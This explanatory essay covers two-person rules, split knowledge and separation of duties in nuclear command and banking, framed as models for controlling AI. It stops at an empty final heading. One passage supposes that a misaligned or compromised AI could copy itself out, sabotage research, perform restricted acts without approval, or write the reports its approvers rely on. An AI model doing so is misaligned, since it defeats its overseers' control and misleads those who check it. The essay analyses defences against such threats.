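# Two-person rules and separation of duties as models for distributing control over AI

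## What a two-person rule is and what it can prevent

A two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to take part before a given act can happen. In security standards it is also called two-person control or dual authorization. Armed forces use it for nuclear weapons, banks for large payments, and operators of cryptographic systems for their most valuable keys. Proposals for AI apply it to acts such as copying a model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable state attackers. It would require two approvals for sensitive operations on the weights of the most advanced models and on the keys that protect those weights.

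A two-person rule only stops an act that one person wants and another would refuse. Two people can still collude to break the rule, and one forged document can mislead them both. Following the rule also takes time, and it sometimes blocks an act that everyone would have wanted.

### The rule and its relatives

Official definitions differ over what the two people must do. The *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* of the US Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for building the country's nuclear weapons, is meant to prevent any lone individual from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or another crucial asset. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *two-person control* more strictly, requiring two authorised people to watch the material continuously and each to be capable of spotting a wrong or unauthorised procedure. Aerospace Corporation's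 *AC-3(2)*, a catalogue entry on defending spacecraft, also recommends that two people be constantly present at any system that can send commands to a spacecraft.

An everyday example of a two-person rule is the bank safe-deposit box, which opens only when the customer's key and the bank's key are used together. Office software usually has a weaker control, in which one person files a request and another approves it, perhaps from a different building. The approver sees the request but not what the requester then does.

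Separation of duties divides a task or a set of related tasks among two or more people, so that fraud needs an accomplice (Zurko and Simon, *Separation of Duties*, 2011). *Describe Internal Controls within an Organization*, an OpenStax textbook chapter, gives the example of a frozen-yogurt shop. An employee who both orders the stock and receives the deliveries can order an extra box of piecrusts and take it home, and the shop will pay for it. If a colleague receives the deliveries, the employee needs that colleague's help to steal, even though no step requires a second approval.

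Ross Anderson (2020) makes the same distinction in *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. Under dual control, people act together to authorise one transaction, while under functional separation they act on it in complementary ways. He thinks functional separation is often the more important of the two, because it divides know-how as well as access.

NIST uses the term *split knowledge* for any division of secret information into parts that separate people control, so that no one person knows the whole. Two shop owners who each memorise half of the six-digit code to the safe have a crude version. An owner who knows three digits has only 1,000 codes left to try, while a stranger has a million. Under the payment-card industry's rule on handling keys, which myctrl.tools reprints, a key simply cut in two does not count as split knowledge. In a proper split,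 one part alone gives no information about the secret, except possibly its length.

Under a k-of-n threshold, any k of n keyholders can act together, but fewer than k cannot. (A keyholder is any person or body whose consent counts toward the threshold, with or without a physical key.) A tennis club that requires two of its three officers to sign each cheque has a 2-of-3 threshold, and the safe-deposit box has a 2-of-2 threshold.

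Thiergart and colleagues would accept either split knowledge or an approval workflow as the technical means of enforcing dual authorization. Split knowledge is stronger, because whoever administers the workflow software may be able to bypass the approval step, while a properly split key can't be used until someone brings its parts together.

### From separation of privilege to AC-3(2)

The computing version of the idea goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which gave eight principles for designing mechanisms that control access to stored information. Under one of these, "separation of privilege", they wrote that, where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than a lock that needs only one. They credited Roger Needham with seeing in 1973 that this mattered for computers. Their examples included safe-deposit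 boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two different people give the correct command. They also noted that computer systems that let users define new protected types of data usually relied on the principle.

Once a mechanism that needs two keys is locked, its owner can store the keys apart and entrust each to a different person, organisation or program. After that, no "single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose what the lock protects. This depends on keeping the keys apart. If both are in one drawer, one burglary is enough, and the second key adds no protection. Saltzer and Schroeder claimed only that the principle protects against single failures, and they offered all eight of their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

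The current official wording is control AC-3(2) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards for US federal systems. It requires an organisation to "enforce dual authorization for" whichever privileged commands or other actions the organisation itself specifies. An organisation can therefore comply in full and leave its most dangerous action off the list.

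According to a note under the control, its purpose is to reduce the risk from insiders, meaning people who misuse their legitimate access. It requires approval from two authorised individuals. NIST asks organisations to consider rotating the duty, so that the same two people have less chance to collude, and to consider the danger of waiting for a second approval when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. NIST's earlier wording, which the security company Tenable reprints in *AC-3(2)*, was more absolute and stated that organisations do not require the second approval in such emergencies.

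A related control, AC-3(10), provides for an audited override, which lets someone in a named role bypass the access controls and leave a record under conditions the organisation sets in advance, such as a threat to human life. This is sensible, but it also creates a way around the two-person rule, and its safety depends on how carefully someone reviews the record. AC-3(2) also does not require the two individuals to be independent of each other, so both may answer to the same manager and rely on the same report.

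### What a second person adds

Suppose each of two keyholders approves one in every hundred bad requests. If their errors are independent, both approve the same bad request with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000, so requiring both approvals is a hundred times safer than relying on one keyholder.

Independence means that whatever corrupts, deceives or disables one keyholder does not thereby do the same to the other. Few real pairs meet that condition completely. Two engineers at one company read the same dashboard, went through the same training and fear the same boss. So let a tenth of each person's failures come from causes that strike both at once. Shared failures then happen at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01, each person keeps a separate failure rate of 0.009, and the joint rate is about

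0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081,

which is one in 925. The second person now makes the arrangement about nine times safer, where independence promised a hundred. More than nine in ten of the remaining joint failures come from the shared causes. Even if only one failure in a hundred is shared, the joint rate is about one in 5,050, roughly double the independent figure.

Reliability engineers call such events common-cause failures and apply the same split, known as the beta-factor model, to redundant equipment such as backup pumps. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reports that, in its experience, an increased potential for common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of the risk from a deficiency at a plant. That evidence concerns machinery, and the tenth used above is an illustrative assumption, not a measured rate among human approvers.

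The calculation also assumes that both keyholders are honest but fallible. If the person making the request means harm, their consent is certain, and the request goes through if the other keyholder approves it, which has a one in a hundred chance. An outside attacker can do better still by deliberately creating a common cause of failure. Anderson points out that taking over two clerks' computers is simpler than corrupting two clerks, especially where a firm configures all its machines alike.

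A two-person rule delays more legitimate requests than a single approver would. If each keyholder is independently reachable 95% of the time, both are reachable 0.95² = 90.25% of the time, so almost one legitimate request in ten has to wait, compared with one in twenty for a single approver. The usual remedy is to add a third keyholder and let any two approve. Engineers call this an r-out-of-n system, which, according to the NIST statistics handbook, needs "at least r" of its n components working. The chance that at least two of the three keyholders are reachable is 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 99.3%.

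But three keyholders form three possible pairs, and any pair can make the mistake. The chance that at least two keyholders wrongly approve is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or one in 3,356, roughly triple the figure for 2-of-2. A dishonest keyholder also has two colleagues to approach instead of one.

The same formulas apply to larger groups. The last column below assumes that a tenth of each person's failures come from a cause that affects every keyholder at once.

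| Arrangement | Act possible when wanted | Joint failure, independent | Joint failure, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 95% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2-of-2 | 90.25% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 2-of-3 | 99.3% | 1 in 3,356 | 1 in 805 |
| 3-of-3 | 85.7% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 3-of-5 | 99.9% | about 1 in 101,500 | 1 in 993 |

If keyholders fail independently, a 3-of-5 rule provides both more safety and more availability than a 2-of-2 rule, which explains the appeal of larger committees. But if a tenth of failures are shared, no arrangement can reduce the chance of a joint failure below one in 1,000, however many people sign. Extra keyholders then improve availability but add very little safety, and the effort would be better spent on finding out what the keyholders have in common.

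Delay also weakens the rule over time, because people who have to work under it look for relief. In Cryptosmith's *Fixing the Insider Threat*, a designer of a secure e-mail system for military command centres recalls that administration was divided among several roles so that no single administrator was all-powerful. Almost immediately after deployment, the designers received orders to make administration as simple as possible, and they merged the roles so that each site had to train only one person. He believes that the US government separates duties only where it has already been harmed, as with cryptographic keys after the Walker spy ring sold many of them to the Soviet Union. This is one engineer's impression, but the incentive he describes is plausible, since sites pay for the extra staff every day and can't see the incidents they prevent.

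### Which act, and whose hands

A two-person rule could require a second person's consent for any of four different acts on an AI model, but a rule that covers one of them does not restrict the other three.

Copying the weights is the hardest to reverse, since nobody can recall a copy that a thief holds. Modifying the model includes further training and changes to its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user writes to it. The developer can usually undo a modification if someone notices it. Releasing the model can mean selling access, which the developer can later withdraw, or publishing the weights, which is as hard to reverse as a theft. Commanding the model means telling a running system what to do. No two people can approve every instruction to a widely used model, so a two-person rule has to be limited to the few commands that matter.

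Anderson's advice for banks is a reasonable guide to which actions most need a two-person rule. He would put extra effort into prevention, perhaps through dual control, where detection comes late and recovery is difficult. Where detection is fast and recovery vigorous, the prospect of being caught may be enough of a deterrent. By that standard, a two-person rule is most needed for model weights, both to prevent theft and to approve publication. A good log and quick reversal might be enough for a change to a system prompt, unless the change could do serious harm within an hour.

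What a two-person rule can prevent also depends on whom it has to restrain. A junior insider is easy to restrain because they have a login, and perhaps a grudge, but no power to appoint the second approver or rewrite the procedure.

A leader can dismiss a reluctant keyholder or announce that the rule no longer applies, so a two-person rule is only an inconvenience to them. Anderson estimates that a real bank has thirty or forty people it just has to trust, including the chief executive and the top system administrators, in effect conceding that dual control does not constrain them. He advises banks to know who these people are, keep their number small, pay them well and watch them discreetly.

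An outside attacker can get around a two-person rule without anyone's agreement by using two sets of working credentials or exploiting a flaw in the software that checks them. The AI system itself can also be a threat. Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned or compromised models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a distinct form of insider threat, and say that their first draft contains no measures specific to it. A model with access to the right machines might perform the restricted act without anyone asking the keyholders to approve it. It might also have written the report that both keyholders rely on.

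### Starting and stopping

Requiring two people to start something is meant to give each of them a veto. If stopping it also requires two people, one keyholder who is corrupt or asleep can keep a dangerous process running. For most hazardous acts, it is therefore sensible to require two people to start but let either of them stop.

If two keyholders are each reachable 95% of the time, a stop that needs both is available 90.25% of the time, while a stop that either can order is available 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of the time. Letting either keyholder order a stop also causes more false alarms. If each would mistakenly stop a sound process on one occasion in a hundred, at least one of them will do so on about two in a hundred.

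Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a mistaken stop does, and for a training run or a software update the harm is usually some lost time. Saltzer and Schroeder made a related argument that access control should refuse by default, because a mechanism that wrongly refuses access fails safely and someone soon complains, while one that wrongly permits it may go unnoticed in normal use. Requiring a second person can also be harmful in an emergency. STIG Viewer (2012), which republishes security guides for US defence systems, includes a warning about the delay in getting a second approval before a command can run, and that delay does the most damage when the command is "stop".

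Letting one person stop an activity alone has two limits. First, some systems, such as a hospital's monitoring software, protect people by running, so switching them off is dangerous. Second, wiping the only copy of a model's weights is irreversible, unlike pausing the model, so destruction of that kind should require two people. NIST cross-references AC-3(2) to its controls on backups and on wiping storage media. Restarting after a pause counts as starting and should require both keyholders again, because otherwise the person who wanted the process to run could undo the other's stop.

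### Telling a real keyholder from a signature

Anyone judging a two-person rule, in AI or elsewhere, needs the answers to four questions:

1. Whom does the rule restrain?
2. Which act needs consent?
3. Are the people who consent independent of one another?
4. Can anyone do the act without asking them?

A two-person rule on a file gives little protection if one person can edit the rule, and many arrangements that look sound on paper have this flaw. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during maintenance and recovery, when people are most inclined to make exceptions. Saltzer and Schroeder also showed that to know whether a user can get at a file, one must check the user's permission, whether the user can change that permission, whether the user can change who is allowed to change it, and so on.

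Asking whether two keyholders are independent assumes that there are two, and a name on an approval form is not enough to establish that. Three tests help determine whether there are.

A keyholder can block the act. Someone who only gives advice or receives a notice afterwards may be useful in other ways, but cannot stop it. The power to block also has to work in practice. If the system treats silence as consent after 24 hours, it will count a keyholder who misses the request while on holiday as having approved it.

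A two-person rule fails if one party can replace the other. This can happen openly, as when a director removes an objector and appoints somebody more agreeable. It can also be done by technical means. Anderson describes a system administrator who creates two fictitious users and uses both to authorise a large payment, so the software records two approvals from one person.

Each keyholder also sees their own evidence. NIST's definition of two-person control implies this by requiring that each person be able to detect a wrong procedure. Its control on changes to computer systems, reprinted in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, explicitly requires both people to have the skill and expertise to tell whether a change correctly implements what was approved. An approver who reads only the requester's summary will repeat any error or lie in it, so the summary is a common cause in the sense of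 the arithmetic above. For a change to an AI model, an approver with their own evidence would have opened the altered file, or run the altered model and looked at what it does.

The last condition, that the second person be expert enough to check the first, is the hardest to meet, because a company can't create expertise by writing a policy, as it can a veto or job protection. Anderson thinks it inevitable that a bank's top engineers know so much more than its auditors that they could do harm if they wanted to. A developer of advanced AI may likewise have only a handful of people able to check its best engineers' work, most of them on the same team.

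## Two-person control of nuclear weapons and the president's exemption

The US Air Force's Two-Person Concept requires people handling nuclear weapons to work in two-person teams, in which each member must be able to promptly recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. The rule applies to the mechanics, guards, aircrews and missile officers who work near the weapons. It does not apply to the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent.

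### The Two-Person Concept

The Air Force designates "no-lone zones" around nuclear weapons, their delivery systems and certain critical components. At least two authorised people must be present for any work inside. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), which it has since replaced, aimed to ensure that a lone individual could not carry out an incorrect or unauthorised act. The current rules, the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-101* (2020), aim only to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The weaker wording is probably more accurate, because the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024, DoD Instruction 3150.02) defines "prevent" as minimising the chance of an event, without absolute assurance.

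A commander authorises each team member, and a supervisor verifies that the person meets the conditions. Each member must hold a current reliability certification, have completed safety training, be assigned to the task, know its safety requirements and be able to detect a partner's error. A member who sees an error must act immediately to stop it and then report it. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they touched nothing. The Air Force allows one member of a larger team to use a lavatory inside the zone, out of everyone's sight, if the compartment gives no access to the weapon and the others know where that person is.

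Several smaller rules prevent pairs in which one person cannot properly check the other. Two people with interim certification cannot form a team, and the guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the partner of someone inside. An unqualified visitor needs a full two-person team as escort, and the escorts must be able to tell if the visitor does something wrong. The rules have at least one gap, since the Air Force forbids interim-certified pilots to fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that a fully certified pilot may fly one alone.

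The Air Force also uses split knowledge in place of a second person. During some maintenance at a missile launch centre, after crews have removed all the critical components, one qualified person may watch the door alone if two combination locks secure it and no individual knows both combinations. In one version, the guard knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other, and the team also fits a numbered seal and confirms the number with somebody off-site. In the other version, the guard knows neither combination.

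The military screens people before they join a team. *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, lists a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of the personnel file, a check of professional qualifications and an interview. Supervisors then re-evaluate people periodically and remove those who no longer meet the standard. According to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article from an Air Force press office, the screening programme excludes both people who might launch without an order and people who might hesitate to turn their keys when ordered. The screening therefore makes team members more trustworthy to each other and less likely to refuse an order from above.

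The Department of Defense bars people with "Sigma 14" access from these two-person teams. Sigma 14 is a Department of Energy category for information about the vulnerability of nuclear weapons to deliberate unauthorised detonation, including ways to bypass the safeguards. The armed services have to track who has received a Sigma 14 briefing. The ban probably exists because someone who knows how to bypass a weapon's protections could do something that an ordinarily trained partner would not recognise as wrong. Team members must therefore know enough to catch a colleague's mistake, but not enough to bypass the weapon's protections. The military can manage this because the people who study a weapon's weaknesses seldom need to handle a deployed one. A bank would find it harder because it cannot easily keep its best engineers away from its computers.

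Personnel may depart from the Two-Person Concept in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, but they must report it afterwards. Exercises that rehearse war plans do not count as emergencies. Even in an emergency, a commander who deviates from a safety rule must wait for an authentic order before using a weapon, according to *Nuclear Surety* (2020), part of the U.S. Air Force's doctrine on nuclear operations.

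### Launching a Minuteman missile

The Minuteman III is the Air Force's land-based intercontinental missile. Its crews work 24-hour shifts in pairs, in launch control centres about 60 feet underground, as Stars and Stripes (2025) reported from a demonstration for journalists. Wiese's account of the current system and the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, about a Cold War launch centre called Delta One, together give the following sequence:

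1. An alarm sounds, and both officers hear a coded order over a speaker.
2. They verify that the message is authentic. Each then takes one of two launch keys from a small red safe.
3. They enable the missiles with a code. One officer who manages the codes compares this to cocking a pistol.
4. They turn their keys at the same moment. At Delta One the two switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not reach both. Wiese describes a key and three further switches that the crew must turn simultaneously.
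5. The key turn sends one "launch vote". The missiles need a second vote from a different crew. At Delta One, the second vote could also come from an airborne command centre.

At Delta One, the crew would have taken less than five minutes to do its part, and the missiles would have taken about another half hour to reach their targets.

A single key turn can send a vote to any number of missiles in the squadron, according to the 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. Each launch centre is responsible for ten missiles and a squadron has 50, so five crews share control of them. Within a centre, control is 2-of-2, because either officer can withhold a key. Across the squadron's crews, it is roughly 2-of-5. An unauthorised launch from the ground would require at least four officers in two separate places and the enabling code.

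Another launch centre can try to inhibit a launch, which gives some protection if two crews go rogue together. But Wiese explains that several centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. On a simple count, where two votes out of five are enough to launch, four crews would have to refuse to block it. Even that might not be enough, because the missiles can be set to accept radio commands from an aircraft.

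The designers made it hard for a few people to launch without an order and equally hard for a few people to block a launch that has been ordered. Each missile officer is therefore a check on the other officer and on impostors, but not on the president. The officers' job is to verify where an order came from, not to judge whether it is a good one.

### Coded locks and the dispute over eight zeros

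The military guards against collusion within a crew by giving someone outside the crew control of something essential. A permissive action link is a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that blocks arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. The people beside the weapon do not normally have the code, so the distant person who holds it acts as an additional keyholder.

Minuteman missiles, nuclear-armed submarines and strategic bombers have comparable controls, which require the crew to receive a code or authorisation from outside. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) states that coded devices in the warhead "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts, so a thief with enough time and skill might still defeat them. Some weapons therefore have further protection, such as a system that senses tampering and automatically destroys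 critical components.

A code works as a separate key only if the crew doesn't already know it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, claimed that until 1977 the code for enabling Minuteman missiles was eight zeros and that every crew knew it. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the Pentagon denied this after the House Armed Services Committee asked about the reports.

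Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's technical manuals. The 1973 manual stated that the code switches would be set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". That wording allows for a different setting in wartime, but Blair found no step in the launch checklist for entering another code. Crews instead moved a switch to "enable". In the 1978 manual, he found a new step telling the crew to insert an unlock code, which by then came with the launch order.

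Blair's best evidence is a declassified official history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force. He quotes a passage in which the command's historians wrote that it had to end each centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. If the code was already inside the launch centre, it added nothing to the protection the crews provided, whether it was eight zeros or a random number. Blair had a cause to promote, as the Air Force had a reputation to defend, but the quoted history supports him on where the code was kept.

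The reason for the change was partly financial. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, which meant the remaining officers would serve more often, so it proposed letting one officer in each crew nap on duty. It needed a technical control to compensate for having only one officer awake. Blair says crews had already been sleeping on shift for years, in violation of the two-man rule, and the Air Force had ignored it. If he is right, neither the lock nor the second person provided the intended safeguard during part of the Cold War.

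### The Anglo-American dual key for Thor missiles

The Thor missiles that the United States supplied to Britain required two keys, one held by each government. The Royal Air Force operated them under this dual-key control from 1958 to 1963, according to the Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom Nuclear Weapon Command, Control, and Communications*. Britain owned and crewed the missiles, while an American force kept custody of the warheads, as Lord Belstead told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1983). A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

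These keyholders were more independent than two missile officers in the same squadron because they answered to different governments, and neither government could replace the other's officer with a more willing one. The governments were still allies facing the same enemy, and a false warning could have misled both, but a reckless decision by one would not have been enough to launch the weapons.

Britain had a dual key for the Thor missiles but not for the American cruise missiles of the 1980s. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, told the House of Commons that the United States would own and operate the cruise missiles under arrangements for "joint control" agreed between the two governments, and he contrasted this with Thor's dual key (Hansard, 1983). An agreement to decide jointly may restrain a government that values its allies, but American crews could physically have launched the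 missiles without Britain's participation.

A version of the older arrangement survives in NATO, where some allied aircraft would carry American nuclear bombs in a war. Under the Department of Defense's manual, the American unit guarding a weapon hands it to the allied unit only after a valid order has arrived through both American and NATO channels.

### Minot, Malmstrom and Sagan's warning

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 bomber with cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale in Louisiana. None of the missiles should have carried nuclear warheads, but six did. For about 36 hours nobody realised the warheads had left storage, and the aircraft stood on the tarmac at both bases without the guard that nuclear weapons require.

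Air Force investigators found that people at several stages had skipped checks meant to catch such a mistake. The crew that fetched the missiles took the wrong set, and the crews that moved and loaded them did not verify what they had. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, where the warheads were dummies. Enough people were present, but they all believed that somebody before them had made sure the missiles were harmless, and this shared belief was a common cause of failure.

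According to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, the Air Force was investigating drug use among missile officers in 2014 when it discovered that 34 of them at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly certification exams, and it eventually decertified 92. The cheating did not bring any missile close to launching, but the exam was part of the evidence that each officer could detect a partner's mistake. Two officers who had copied the same answers could both look competent when neither was. The Air Force also expects its personnel to report unreliable colleagues immediately, but a large group at Malmstrom had either taken part in the cheating or kept quiet about it.

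Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, gave a general explanation for such failures in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He argued that the extra guards many people wanted at nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001 could make those facilities less secure, and he gave three reasons.

Extra guards can introduce common-cause failures, because any of them might be working for the enemy. If one guard in a hundred would help a thief, a force of ten has about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including at least one such guard, who would know the patrols and carry a weapon. Guards may also leave the tedious checking to one another, as happened at Minot. Managers who believe they have several layers of protection may become overconfident and take risks that offset the extra safety.

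The first of these arguments is weaker against a two-person rule than against a large guard force. Ten guards who can each open a vault alone create ten opportunities for betrayal. If opening it takes two of them, a traitor has to find another traitor or deceive an honest colleague. Some of the danger returns if planners add keyholders without requiring more of them to agree.

Shirking and overconfidence apply fully here, because a second signature can make the first signatory careless. The usual remedy is to give each person a separate task and their own evidence, and to test them. For example, investigators can occasionally place a mislabelled missile in a storage bunker to see whether the second check is actually done. This answers Sagan only where managers keep testing after years without an accident, and Minot suggests that this is hard to sustain. Sagan wanted planners to ask how an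 extra layer would change the behaviour of people in the other layers, but he did not oppose redundancy itself.

The Soviet submarine B-59 is the best-known case in which an additional person may have prevented nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the submarine, which carried a nuclear torpedo, to the surface. In the popular version, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo and the political officer agreed, but the rules also required the consent of a third officer, Vasily Arkhipov, who refused.

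Much of this rests on the later recollections of Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer who was aboard. Historians disagree over how close Savitsky came to firing, and other veterans of the mission have doubted Orlov's account. It's also unclear whether a formal three-person rule existed. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and happened to be travelling on B-59, so he may simply have calmed down an exhausted colleague of equal rank. If so, the incident shows the value of a second opinion, but not of a rule requiring one. Arkhipov could not have intervened if the captain of another submarine had lost his temper.

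### The president's sole authority

DoD Instruction 3150.02 names the president as "the sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons". It also defines deliberate unauthorised use to include a nuclear detonation that the president has not authorised. By that definition, a detonation the president orders cannot be unauthorised. The screening, paired keys and codes all guard against other people overriding the president's decision, but they place no check on the decision itself.

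While he was vice president, Dick Cheney told Fox News that a military aide with the nuclear codes follows the president everywhere, and that the president "doesn't have to check with anybody", including Congress and the courts. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) quotes the interview and reports that constitutional lawyers who debated his claim afterwards found no definitive legal rebuttal.

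Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, encountered this exemption in 1973 while training to be a missile officer. He asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. In a later interview quoted in Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, Hering said he had assumed that checks existed to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

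The Air Force removed Hering from the course and told him he had no "need to know" how to tell whether a launch order was lawful. Hering told a board of inquiry that his oath obliged him to carry out only lawful orders. In an interview, he said that an officer could not really know when turning the key whether he was keeping that oath. The board recommended his discharge. After two years of appeals he left the service and became a long-distance truck driver. The *Slate* article is openly sympathetic to Hering, and its writer dedicated a book to him. The Air Force's position is still easy to understand, because a crew cannot launch within minutes if it first investigates the president's state of mind. Any second judgement would have to be made earlier, by somebody who knows more than an underground crew.

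Such a judgement may have existed informally for a while. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary at the time of Hering's question, reportedly worried about Richard Nixon's behaviour during the Watergate scandal. He is said to have told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the president. If the story is true, Schlesinger made his own consent a requirement without the authority to do so. The arrangement also depended on commanders being willing to disobey the president until they had checked with Schlesinger.

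A formal requirement for a second official's consent would protect against a president who is drunk, ill, deceived or malicious, as long as the same cause did not affect both people. The main argument against it is that getting consent could take too long. A 1975 report from Project RAND, an Air Force research programme, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision (National Security Archive, 2019). If missiles from a nearby enemy submarine took 15 minutes to arrive, detecting them, briefing the president and deciding would have to take no more than eight minutes in total. Looking for a second official could use up much of that time. An enemy might also hope to win by killing or isolating that official first.

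Defenders of sole authority also worry that publicly requiring two people's consent might weaken deterrence, because an enemy could hope that the two would disagree. Air Force doctrine refers to a "usability paradox", in which nuclear weapons must be usable enough to convince an enemy that retaliation would be quick, but not so usable that one person or a mechanical fault could set them off.

The time limit comes partly from the choice of war plan, and it matters most if the United States wants to launch its land-based missiles before an attack can destroy them. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who said that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks. He said military planners never accepted this and built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead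 arrived. The same deadline does not apply to missiles on submarines at sea. A president willing to wait and use those missiles would have time to consult, but would lose many land-based missiles.

The argument from time also has little bearing on a nuclear attack that the United States starts. Nobody is about to destroy the missiles in that case, so a president can spend an hour persuading a colleague. Requiring a second person's consent only for first use would not slow retaliation. Hering later called for stringent checks, "especially" on pre-emptive strikes.

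The weak point of such a rule is deciding which case applies. A president who wanted to avoid the second consent could claim to have intelligence that an attack was imminent. The exception should therefore depend on evidence that the president does not control, such as a report from the officers who run the early-warning satellites and radars that missiles are in flight. This would take away one easy excuse for a first strike, but the danger of mistaken retaliation would remain, because those sensors have produced false alarms.

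The choice of the second official matters just as much. The defence secretary understands the plans and is usually easy to reach, but the president can dismiss a secretary who objects. The president cannot dismiss the vice president or a leader of Congress, but they may know less about the weapons, and in a crisis they would probably hear the same briefing from the same general as the president. Sagan's worry about shirking applies here too, because a second official who assumes that the president has seen better intelligence may consent without judging the case. Naming several eligible officials, any one of whom could consent, would reduce the risk that nobody is available. However, the president could then call each of them until one agreed, unless the rule made a refusal final.

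## Dual control in banks

Dual control fails in banks for reasons that more time would not fix, even though it should work better there than almost anywhere else. A bank usually has far more time than a missile crew. A payment can wait an hour for a second person's approval, and the bank can sometimes recover money it sent by mistake.

### From entry to reconciliation

Suppose a company asks its bank to pay a supplier £48,000. One clerk, the maker, types in the supplier's account and the amount. A second clerk, the checker, compares the entry with the customer's instruction. This two-person check is called the four-eyes principle. For large payments, some banks add an approver, who does a final review. Citibank called its three-person version a "six-eye" procedure, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*, a law firm's note on a case described below.

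A careful bank makes the checker retype the amount without seeing the maker's entry, and its software holds the payment if the two amounts differ. A checker who only reads the maker's screen can easily miss a wrong digit. The software also has to stop makers from approving their own entries, and it has to add related payments together. Otherwise a clerk who needs approval for anything above £10,000 can pay £48,000 in five instalments of £9,600 without approval.

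After the payment is released, the money moves between banks, often through accounts that both hold at a central bank. This step is called settlement. The "back office" staff who handle it should not report to the person who ordered the transaction.

In the last step, reconciliation, someone who took no part in the payment compares the bank's ledger with a statement from the other bank. If the ledger shows £48,000 and the statement shows £84,000, the reconciler investigates. By then the money has gone, so reconciliation cannot prevent the loss. But it can expose a mistake that the maker, checker and approver all made, because it relies on a record that nobody in the paying bank wrote.

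### The Clark–Wilson model

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned these commercial habits into a formal policy for computer systems. They argued that computer security research had followed the military in concentrating on secrecy, while companies worry more about false records. Their central requirement, as set out in Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity*, is that no user, even an authorised one, may change data in a way that loses or corrupts the company's assets or accounts. Their paper drew enough interest for a workshop that October. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* gives the policy's three foundations as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

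The model starts from data that must always satisfy some test. For a bank's accounts, the test could be

yesterday's balance + deposits − withdrawals = today's balance.

If the bank held £1,000,000 yesterday, took in £200,000 and paid out £150,000, today's balance must be £1,050,000. Clark and Wilson then laid down rules for changing the data, which in simplified form are:

1. Users can change protected data only through approved programs. Each program must leave the data valid if it was valid before. A transfer program, for example, takes the same sum from one account that it adds to another, and nobody can simply open the ledger and edit a balance.
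2. The system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. One entry might let Asha run "enter payment" on supplier accounts, and another might let Ben run "approve payment" on them.
3. Someone certifies that this list separates duties properly, so that no user has every permission needed for a fraud.
4. The system verifies each user's identity and records every change in a log that users can add to but not alter.
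5. Whoever certifies a program or changes the list of its permitted users cannot run that program.

The fifth rule stops administrators from granting themselves a missing permission and then using it. To make a fraudulent payment, an administrator needs an accomplice who can run the payment program.

A fixed list of who may enter payments and who may approve them is awkward in a small office, where Asha and Ben may each need to do both. The bank then has to forbid each of them to approve payments they entered, so the software must record who did what to each payment.

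No program can check whether the ledger matches reality, so Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duties. In a frozen-yogurt shop, for example, one employee orders the stock and another receives it. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* points out that a company can also count its stock and cash and compare them with the computer's records.

### Barings, Bangladesh Bank and Citibank

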